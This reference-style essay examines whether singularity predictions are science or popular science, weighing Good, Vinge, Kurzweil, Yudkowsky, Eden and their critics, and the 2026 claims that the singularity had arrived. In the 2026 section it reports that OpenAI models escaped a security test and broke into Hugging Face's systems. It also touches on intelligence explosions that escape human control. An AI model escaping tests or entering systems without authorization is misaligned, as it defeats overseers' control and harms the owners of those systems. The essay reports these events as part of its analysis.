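# Whether predictions of a technological singularity are science or popular science: how critics and proponents judge the evidence

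## What a singularity prediction claims

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that nobody can forecast human life beyond it. A singularity prediction is a claim that such a point will come, usually with a date or a range of dates. Most of these predictions give machine intelligence as the main cause, on the reasoning that human brains have so far set the pace of invention and better minds would invent faster. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and inventors have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Many researchers have dismissed it as popular science, and some as faith or pseudoscience, while its defenders point to measured trends in computing and to a short argument about feedback. The two sides disagree partly because different writers have used the word "singularity" for different claims.

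### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The present sense of "singularity" goes back to one sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend and fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave no date or mechanism and did not mention thinking machines. Later writers cite the remark as their starting point, but it is a second-hand report of a conversation, with no supporting argument.

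In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and this would start a run of improvements that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes today's leading AI systems.

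Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted both men and used von Neumann's word, "singularity", for their combined ideas. Vinge, a mathematics professor at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world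 would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

The best-known dates come from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He expected both the hardware and the software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, the book predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Kurzweil set the singularity itself at 2045. He wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when the book was published.

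### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that is easier to get wrong.

Kurzweil's school, *accelerating change*, mainly claims that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when it will cross a given threshold.

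The *event horizon* is Vinge's school, with a name from the boundary around a black hole past which no outside observer can see. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the result will be strange in kind, well beyond a supply of better gadgets. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind as clever as the new ones could work out what they would do. Yudkowsky's illustration is the chess computer Deep Blue: anyone who could say where it would move would have to play at its level. (The illustration also limits the claim, since a spectator who cannot name the next move may still be able to say who will win.)

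The *intelligence explosion* is the view of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is only that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission does in a nuclear chain reaction above the critical point, and that the process produces minds far beyond human ones before it reaches a physical limit. Neither claim requires progress to follow a smooth curve.

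Yudkowsky thinks the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, the forecaster cannot know what 2099 will be like. If the strong explosion claim is true, the extended curve is too slow, because minds running at the speed of transistors would by then be doing the engineering.

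Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. A century of falling prices for computation supports accelerating change, but human engineers brought those prices down, so the record doesn't show what happens when machines do the designing. Vinge himself described a world with very powerful hardware and no intellectual runaway. Conversely, AI might improve slowly and irregularly for decades, and a feedback loop might still start once a machine could do the research. The future could become unforeseeable without either accelerating change or a feedback loop, because a single superhuman mind that could not improve itself might still be impossible to predict. A sudden jump in machine ability far above the trend would support the strong explosion claim but count against a date predicted from a smooth curve.

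Kurzweil's book nevertheless contains all three: accelerating curves, a "rapid redesign cycle" in which nonbiological intelligence improves itself, and a horizon that people today find hard to see past. Readers who are persuaded of the first by the graphs may easily become confident in the other two as well.

### Eden's definition

Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looked instead for what the rival accounts have in common. Eden worked at the Sapience Project, a London think tank, and had helped edit a volume in which proponents and critics answered one another's essays. He concluded that every careful account that predicts a singularity by mid-century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

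He uses *superintelligence* to mean minds so far above the human level that an IQ score no longer measures anything useful about them. *Discontinuity* is a turning point in human history, lasting anywhere from a few hours to several decades depending on the account. *Acceleration* is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, but accounts differ widely over which quantity, so two writers who agree that "progress is accelerating" may be measuring different things. Good wrote about intelligence, Kurzweil about computations per second for a fixed sum of money, the economist Robin Hanson about economic growth, and the physicist Eric Chaisson about the flow of energy through a given mass of matter.

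Eden's definition is more demanding than Yudkowsky's list. Any one of the schools on that list could be right while the others are wrong, but a singularity in Eden's sense needs all its elements together, so a critic only has to reject one. Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. As Eden reports, he expects something beyond present sentient beings but sees no reason to think that step any more important than earlier ones in the long growth of complexity in the universe.

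Eden also found that people use the word for two different outcomes. In one, artificial minds overtake humanity and may threaten its existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. He blames much of the confusion in the press on writers who mix the two up. The definition does not specify how superintelligence would come about, and an intelligence explosion is only one possible route.

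### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

"Acceleration" has another ambiguity, which a little mathematics removes. Let N be the growing quantity, N₀ its initial value, and t the time in years.

- Exponential growth: N = N₀ × 2^(t/T). The quantity doubles every T years, for ever.
- Hyperbolic growth: N = N₀ × C/(C − t). The doubling times shrink, and N becomes infinite when t reaches C.
- Logistic growth (the S-curve): N = K/(1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt)). Growth looks exponential at first, at a rate close to r, and then levels off at a ceiling K.

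Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth differ in how the percentage rate of growth changes as the quantity gets bigger. In exponential growth the rate stays the same, as with a bank balance at fixed interest. In hyperbolic growth it rises in proportion to the quantity, so a balance twice as large would earn twice the interest rate. In logistic growth it falls towards zero as the quantity nears its ceiling. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10.

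| Year | Exponential (T = 10) | Hyperbolic (C = 20) | Logistic (K = 10, r = 0.081) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.73 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20.00 | 3.42 |
| 20 | 4.00 | infinite | 3.60 |
| 40 | 16.00 | no value | 7.40 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 9.97 |

Someone with data for only the first ten years would have trouble telling the columns apart. At year 5 the exponential and logistic values differ by about one per cent, and measurements of technology are seldom precise enough to show the difference. By year 100 one quantity has grown a thousandfold and another has levelled off just short of 10. This late divergence is the basic hazard of extrapolation, the extension of a measured trend beyond the data.

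The hyperbolic column reaches infinity because its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, and these endless intervals add up to only 20 years. Doubling times can also shrink without producing a singularity. If the doublings took 10 years, then 5, then 3⅓, then 2½ (ten divided by one, two, three, four), and so on, their total would grow without limit, and the quantity would be finite at every date. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, argues that a literal singularity in AI would need machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that falls to zero. The writer knows of no theoretical basis for expecting that.

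An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and no date on it is special, because it has the same shape everywhere. An observer at any point sees a gentle slope behind and a steep one ahead. In "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay on his site The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly described the singularity as a rising curve that seems to approach infinity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded the mathematics and agreed that the growth is smooth and the singularity is not a discrete event. He called infinity "not relevant" because he had meant "singularity" as a comparison with the horizon of a black hole.

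Kurzweil replied that a smooth curve can still have abrupt effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the same doublings began from 10 million and changed society. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the threshold depend on a judgement about society rather than on the curve itself. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expects computing to reach a level by then that he considers large enough to count. AI Impacts describes the date as an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much computation would cause a large disruption. Kurzweil set the threshold at a billion times all human intelligence. He has machine intelligence doubling every year, so a threshold of a million times would be reached about ten years sooner.

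### What "popular science" can mean

Critics who call singularity predictions popular science may have any of three complaints in mind, and each needs its own test.

One complaint is that advocates argue for the singularity in trade books, magazines and films, where no referee checks their claims. The early record is mixed. Good's paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a technical series, while Vinge's went from a NASA symposium to the *Whole Earth Review*, and Kurzweil's book came from a commercial publisher. Testing this complaint requires historical evidence about who published where, and why. A poor venue is a reason for caution, since errors survive longer there, but it has no effect on whether a trend continues. Popular venues can mislead critics too. Eden grants that the "pulp" singularity of film, with its malevolent robots, is not a scientific hypothesis, but complains that critics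 often attack film plots that most serious writers on the subject have explicitly rejected.

Another complaint is that the idea is too vague to be wrong, but the predictions differ in what observations would count against them. Ulam's sentence rules out nothing. Good's forecast could fail, and the twentieth century did end without an ultraintelligent machine, but he had put the odds only a little above even, and forecasts made at such odds often miss. Vinge gave a range of years and said that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design. Kurzweil gives exact dates but is less exact about what should happen on them. There is no unit for checking whether one intelligence is a billion times more powerful than another. Penguin's text for his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is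 Nearer*, keeps 2045 but describes it as the time by which people will be able to connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

The remaining complaint is weak inference from data, which a critic can raise even when the prediction is clear. It depends on whether the measured growth is real, whether it will last, and whether the measured quantity is relevant enough to the conclusion. The last question gets the least attention. Vinge reported that at an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case, Vinge wrote, the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. Even if computing power doubled every year, the difference between those estimates would move the date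 of parity by about 23 years.

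## Why critics call the predictions popular science, faith or pseudoscience

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report, *The Singularity*, with contributions from several well-known critics. It included an essay by Glenn Zorpette called "Waiting for the Rapture", after "the rapture of the geeks", a joke name for the idea. Some of the writing relied more on ridicule than on argument. First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes a writer in the magazine who rejected Kurzweil's belief that some people now alive will live indefinitely "because we all know it's wrong". A shared feeling like this is weak evidence, about as weak as the vivid pictures of the future that the magazine was mocking. Two other contributors, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, gave reasons.

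### Imagined futures and extended curves

Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* quotes Pinker, who saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Pinker said that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. He gave the examples of domed cities, underwater cities, commuting by jet pack, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, which people imagined when he was a child but which never arrived. He added that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

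The principle is correct, but the list adds little to it. Pinker picked only failures, and a fair count would include fantasies that came true, such as men walking on the moon. His argument also works only against people who believe in the singularity because they can picture it. Good gave a mechanism and Kurzweil gave graphs. Either may be wrong, but a critic has to show where. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepts that physical calculation can produce rationality and that the brain's feats have a physical explanation, and he doesn't claim that thinking machines are impossible. He objects that there is no evidence a singularity is coming.

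The remark about pixie dust is a more specific objection, and Kurzweil accepts part of it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records that he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and considered the software of intelligence even more critical. He expected to get that software by reverse-engineering the brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he answered critics who said that software hardly improves by comparing two speech recognition programs. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. A much better program cost $50 when he was writing. The example shows that software improves, but not that it improves as fast as hardware, or that the same kind of progress leads from recognising speech to general intelligence.

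In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) doubts that technological change is accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less change than she did. He grants that computing and the birth-control pill mattered a great deal, but denies that the development of the pill and other reproductive technologies is accelerating. He also rejects the long-run productivity chart that is almost flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He thinks it reflects the spread of capitalism, an economic system that depends on growth, and he distinguishes new markets from new technology.

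Comparing two lifetimes is a poor way to measure progress. One reader commented under the article that its illustrated timeline showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer, and that the result depended on which inventions Nordmann chose. Another expected to agree with him, but ended up with a very long list of what had changed since about 1957. Neither Nordmann nor his readers had a unit for adding up inventions, so the comparison can't show which lifetime saw more progress.

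His criticism of extrapolation is better. Moore's law held for so long, he argues, partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to stay on it. Nobody has made a similar commitment in medicine or brain science, yet enthusiasts apply the same curve to those fields. His example is the direct link between brain and computer. A user could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts said that if progress continued at that rate, the link would match the speed of speech by 2020.

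This forecast of 2020 is weak because it assumes a slowdown that the two measurements do not show. The rate grew twentyfold in four years. At constant exponential growth, it would have reached 800 bits a minute in 2010, 16,000 in 2014 and 320,000 in 2018. Ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute and eight bits a letter, comes to about 7,000 bits a minute, so the rate would have passed speech in about 2013 and been more than forty times faster by 2018. Nordmann's own objection is that the extrapolation ignores what limits the speed, which is the great concentration a user needs to send each bit. To remove that limit, researchers would have to know much more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

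Nordmann makes the same point about the "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from one drop of blood. Doctors already have more data than they can use, so adding more does not improve diagnosis by a matching amount. This objection holds, and it applies to any forecast that uses one measured quantity to stand for a different, more important one. But it counts mainly against arguments like Kurzweil's. As the reader who made the long list pointed out, a history of acceleration would support the prediction of a singularity, but a singularity could happen without one. That reader asked whether enough computing power could somehow produce an AI that improves itself, which Nordmann hardly discusses.

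### The charge of faith

Other critics compare belief in the singularity to religion. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) make the most careful version of this comparison in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They later published the paper, with Paul Bello as third author, in the essay volume that Eden co-edited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* defines fideism as the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even opposed to it. A fideist doesn't claim to have proof or evidence and considers neither necessary.

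Bringsjord and his colleagues start with beliefs about weighty, unseen events that are remote in time. The standard example is belief in the miracles of Christianity. A rationalist supports such a belief by deducing it from premises that are certain, and an empiricist by giving evidence that makes it probable. Either argument is only as strong as its weakest step. Bringsjord and his colleagues find that the case for the singularity meets neither standard, and conclude that its believers are fideists, who rely on faith instead. They say that some thinkers, such as Kierkegaard, take fideism seriously in religion, but that even there believers such as Descartes and Leibniz thought it wishful. They doubt that it has any place in science and engineering.

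Their main target is the philosopher David Chalmers's version of Good's argument, whose first premise is that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. They reply that human minds might compute things that no ordinary computer can, for instance by completing an infinite number of steps. If so, and if people can build only ordinary computers, AI will never reach the human level. Nobody has shown that this is true, but their objection requires only that it is consistent, because then Chalmers's premise could be false and is not certain.

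That reply defeats a claim of certainty but leaves open how probable the premise is. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "yes" side of a debate book in which Bringsjord was to write the "no" side, points out that no argument that thinking is beyond computation has won the general acceptance that the standard proofs of non-computability have. Vinge, answering the essay in the same volume, wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. He argued that people discussing future engineering can rarely combine reasoning with decisive experiments, so they have to draw up several scenarios and watch for the symptoms and benchmarks that would favour one over another. He was content for some of the people involved to be rather fideistic, because he thought that without such entrepreneurs the world would have fewer failures but would also lose or postpone many innovations.

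Even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows only that believers lack good reasons, and the authors themselves do not conclude that the singularity won't happen. Someone who was sure of winning the lottery had no good reason to be sure, even if the ticket wins. The charge therefore applies to people who treat the singularity as certain. Whether it also applies to someone who considers the singularity fairly probable depends on whether the empirical evidence is as poor as the authors say, and comparing the believer to Kierkegaard doesn't help to decide that.

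Diane Proudfoot, also writing in Eden's volume, concentrated on the promise that people will survive death by copying their minds into software. She found close parallels with the religious hope of an afterlife, and drew on terror management theory, a psychological theory about how people defend themselves against thoughts of death, to explain the appeal of both. She also argued that the copy would not be the original person. If a technician makes two back-ups from one scan of a person's brain, they cannot both be that person, because they would then be the same individual. Neither has a better claim than the other, so each is a mere copy. If the technician makes only one, it is still a mere copy, because it has no better claim than the others that might have been made.

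Philosophers dispute this reasoning. The systems scientist Francis Heylighen agreed with Proudfoot about the religious parallels but dismissed her fine distinctions as nitpicking. Even if the reasoning were correct, it would not refute most singularity predictions, because a machine could design better machines whether or not anyone survives being copied into one. Proudfoot acknowledged in a note that the psychological explanation does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion.

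In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci argues that Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world gave rise to the belief that computers will soon become "transcendently intelligent" and that people will upload their minds. Geraci and Robinson describe the "pop science claims" of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as borrowing their structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation. This influence may explain why the idea spread so easily, but it doesn't show whether the graphs are accurate, because the source of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Cannon (2011), writing from a religious perspective in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, argues that the singularity is compatible with religious views but is not itself a religion.

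The same reply applies to the complaint that the idea comes from science fiction. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity "Sci-Fi's Faith-Based Initiative" and gives weight to Vinge's work as a novelist. His profession is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Eden complained that critics often attack film plots instead of the published hypotheses, and that some even attribute these plots to writers who had taken care to distance themselves from them. He says the hypotheses describe a danger that comes from indifference, not from malice like that of the machine in *Terminator*. His example is the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction without intending to. He names two press articles as instances but gives no count, and as an editor of the volume he was defending his own subject, so "often" is an insider's impression.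 Still, there are clear cases, such as deBoer's *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*. It lists four things that would have to happen: AI becomes able to improve itself, becomes superintelligent, acquires intentions, and comes to want to destroy humanity. The last comes from the film's plot, but deBoer's doubts about the first two do concern the hypothesis.

### The charge of historicism

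Perone's 2017 objection comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws of development, and that whoever discovers these laws can predict the future with the authority of science. Popper had political prophets in mind, above all Marxists. Perone makes the same criticism of futurists who put forward "exponential laws" of technology. He says he is criticising only the claim that the predictions are scientific, not the predictions themselves or their importance.

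Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who could would already know it. He also distinguished laws, which hold wherever their conditions hold, from trends, which last only as long as the circumstances behind them. People who mistake a trend for a law stop asking about those circumstances.

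Kurzweil's *law of accelerating returns*, which holds that technology as a whole improves exponentially because each technology gives way to a faster one, is an obvious target for critics. Eden lists other attempts to bring all the various accelerations under one law of nature, beginning with a chapter that the historian Henry Adams wrote in 1904. Nordmann's account of Moore's law shows why it matters whether such a regularity is a law or a trend. If chips improved on schedule because companies paid to keep them on schedule, the regularity was a trend, and it could end when the companies stopped paying.

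However, the objection applies to fewer predictions than Perone suggests. Popper's argument rules out predicting what will be discovered, but a forecaster can often predict a total without knowing its parts. An insurer can estimate next year's deaths without knowing who will die, and an engineer could forecast the price of computing in five years without knowing how the chips would work. Such a forecast can be wrong, but it can also be tested. Popper also remarked, in a passage Perone quotes, that prophets run little risk of exposure because they can always retreat to less sweeping claims. Kurzweil made that harder by publishing dates.

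The charge of historicism hardly applies to Good's argument. Good claimed that if a machine surpasses people at every intellectual task, including the design of machines, then an intelligence explosion follows. This conditional claim is about what one kind of machine would do, and it doesn't depend on a law of history. Vinge even agrees with Popper about the limits of foresight, since he expects a future that people cannot predict. The charge still applies to anyone who presents an exponential curve as a law that must continue.

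### McDermott and Goertzel

The historicist charge is about the status of the predictions, while Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, asked whether Kurzweil's conclusion follows from his premises. His seven-page article, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006), appeared in the academic journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The next year, the journal published a reply by Ben Goertzel, who researches human-level AI. Proulx (2007), in a summary of Goertzel's article, lists three objections from McDermott.

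McDermott first objects that Kurzweil gives no proof that a singularity is upon us. If "proof" means certainty, this repeats the argument of Bringsjord and his colleagues. But Kurzweil's derivation also has a gap. He measures hardware and forecasts hardware equal to a brain's, but he also needs software, which his graphs do not measure. For that, he relies on his confidence that scientists will copy the software from the brain in time.

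McDermott next argued that scientists could scan a brain into a computer and still not understand intelligence. That is true, but a working copy might think without anyone understanding how. The lack of understanding would matter more when somebody tried to improve the copy and had to know what to change. Brain scanning has since become less important, because developers built today's leading systems by training artificial neural networks on very large amounts of data, without scanning a brain and without a full theory of intelligence. Kurzweil was too confident about scanning, but the lack of understanding that McDermott described did not block progress either.

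The third objection is that machines will not be able to increase their capacities without limit. No physical process can, so a singularity prediction that requires infinite intelligence fails. An intelligence explosion in Good and Yudkowsky's sense requires only that improvements continue until machines far surpass people. McDermott's point does not establish whether the limit lies just above the human level or very far above it.

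Goertzel (2007), in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, considered these arguments and "found [them] wanting", but he did not defend Kurzweil's certainty. He thought Kurzweil had described one plausible future very well, in which human-level AI first arrives by copying the brain. But because people tend to be overconfident, he thought Kurzweil should have given confidence intervals for his estimates. Goertzel preferred to lay out several scenarios, including steady incremental progress, a dead end and various kinds of singularity. In his favourite alternative, AI programs would learn by acting in virtual worlds. He suggested talking parrots in the online game *Second Life*, which thousands of human players would teach to speak.

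The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both denied that Kurzweil had shown his scenario to be the one that will happen. Goertzel still considered the singularity a serious hypothesis. A list of scenarios is enough to support that view, but not to support a date such as 2045.

### The undefined term in the summer of 2026

deBoer rejects an assumption behind all these arguments, that people know what they are arguing about. He writes that nobody has given clear criteria for when a singularity has begun, so no observation could ever show a prediction to be wrong, and that a claim that cannot be shown to be wrong is not scientific. This complaint faced a practical test in 2026, when prominent people began to say that the singularity had already started.

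The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk then wrote that the singularity had arrived. On 25 July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called talk of the singularity "made up". Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. In the best-known break-in, OpenAI models escaped a security test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

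Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of these executives had said what they meant. He tried several definitions and found that none fitted. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman on 31 July in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They wrote that the term has a precise meaning, which they took from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself repeatedly, so fast that people can no longer predict or control it.

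Riemer and Peter's definition is narrower than Vinge's. Vinge wrote that the cause of the singularity would be "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence", and some of the routes he described involved improving human beings. He expected a runaway to follow, but Riemer and Peter make that expected consequence part of the definition. Each of the critics' tests needs checking against the older texts in this way.

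Riemer and Peter object that a language model cannot change itself in use. Its parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards. To make a better one, people must organise another training run. This description is fair, but Good's definition requires only a machine that can design better machines, and a model with fixed parameters could do that by designing its successor. The important question is how much of the design work people still do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as The Week reports, sees "first stirrings" of self-improvement but thinks that current AI lacks continual learning, so that it resembles a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". That could seriously hinder long research projects, which is a reason to doubt that an explosion is near, but continual learning is not part of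 the definition.

**Human control.** Marcus argues that people can still switch the systems off, and that a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the break-in. This counts against definitions in which technology escapes human control, but not against Good's, which Marcus quotes in full. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. He therefore allowed for an intelligence explosion that people still control. Vinge also treated it as an open question whether people could guide events so as to survive.

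Riemer and Peter say that "surpass" makes no sense because people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's figure of a billion times human intelligence. It is weaker against Good, who required a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in *every* intellectual activity. An athlete who wins every event at a meeting is the best competitor there, however the events are weighted. Current systems fail Good's condition because their abilities are uneven, but the condition still makes sense. His mechanism may not even require superiority at everything, since a system that was poor at many tasks but outstanding at AI research could start the feedback.

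Bringsjord and his colleagues had similarly complained that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence differs from human intelligence. Vinge answered with a minimum case he called "weak superhumanity", in which a machine that passes a demanding Turing test is run much faster, a difference that can at least be measured.

Researchers have also tried to construct a general scale. Eden describes one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by how well it reaches goals across many environments. The score is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all the environments that a computer could simulate. V is how well the agent does in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. Because the formula gives a single number, it shows that one scale is possible in principle. But no program can calculate K in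 general, and the weights reflect a choice, so the formula doesn't settle how a real machine compares with a person.

Marcus also draws a test from Good's definition, which requires a machine to match the best people at everything. He uses ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. By his count, current AI can do at most two. Even if he has miscounted by several tasks, AI still can't do them all, so Altman and Musk were wrong on Good's definition. Musk's examples, breaking into computers and proving theorems, don't support the claim either, because neither is designing better machines, though the skills may help with it.

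Marcus's economic tests have no such basis, because neither Good nor Vinge made employment or prices part of the definition. He notes that some employers are rehiring staff after boasting that AI had replaced them, and that an age of abundance has not arrived. Both observations bear on how useful AI is now.

Benchmark scores can count against the claim more easily than they can support it, because Good's condition covers every intellectual activity. Live Science cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests whether a system can learn new skills. The best model scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, while people score close to 100. A score below the human level is enough to fail the condition, but a model with a perfect score would still have to match people at everything else.

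The complaint about vagueness is hardest to answer for the event-horizon version, in which the singularity is the point where forecasting fails. Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the horizon without noticing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight, because every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point to someone standing there. If both are right, nobody can check the claim "we are in the singularity" when it is made. It is also unclear whose forecasts have to fail, since a better forecaster may be able to predict what happens after the date at which another gives up. *Against The Singularity* objects that a model's breakdown is a fault in the model, not an event in the future.

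deBoer's charge therefore holds for what Altman and Musk said, since neither stated what would prove him wrong. It does not hold for Good's hypothesis, which names the activity to watch. One of the harshest critics that summer accepted that this activity is changing. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk was "talking nonsense" and that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. But the point at which improvements in AI come mainly from AI that writes and optimises its own code, he said, is "certainly a thing slowly arriving".

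## How the subject came to be argued outside academic AI

For decades after Good published his paper, few university AI researchers wrote about an intelligence explosion. Inventors, novelists and self-taught theorists took up the subject instead, in trade books, on internet forums and at conferences they organised. When critics call the singularity popular science, they are partly complaining about this history. AI researchers had reasons to stay away, some of them good, but their absence is only indirect evidence about whether the idea is right.

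### AI winters and the sociology of expectations

AI researchers had learned to be careful about promises. Some founders of the field forecast human-level machines within a generation. When the machines did not appear, funders cut their support in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, periods known in the field as "AI winters". In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) attributes the early overoptimism to diminishing returns, because AI projects often made quick gains and then ran into great difficulty. Researchers who had lived through a winter had reason not to promise superhuman machines. This probably explains some of the later silence, though it is an inference from their situation.

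Sociologists have studied this pattern in many technologies. The *sociology of expectations*, the subject of a 2006 journal editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (*The sociology of expectations in science and technology*), examines how promises about future technology affect what people do now. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that many ventures depend on such promises for momentum. This dependence is greatest before there is a product to sell, when investors must keep paying although nobody can show that the technology is useful. Promises also attract allies, because engineers, suppliers and officials begin to plan for the technology. Problems arise if the technology is late. Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes "cycles of hype and disappointment", and an AI winter is a severe disappointment of this kind.

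An expectation can also help to fulfil itself, as Nordmann argued about Moore's law. So when a forecast comes true, the forecaster may have understood the technology or may have persuaded the people building it.

Kurzweil's books gave readers a date to prepare for, and organisations grew up around the idea. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, and it ran workshops and a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded the unaccredited Singularity University to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies. Donors and paying students could keep such organisations going without research grants. Advocates could therefore keep promoting the idea despite academic indifference, but they also had less need to satisfy referees, who might have made them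 state it more exactly.

### The AAAI panel and boundary-work

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. The members held discussions by email and telephone for months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

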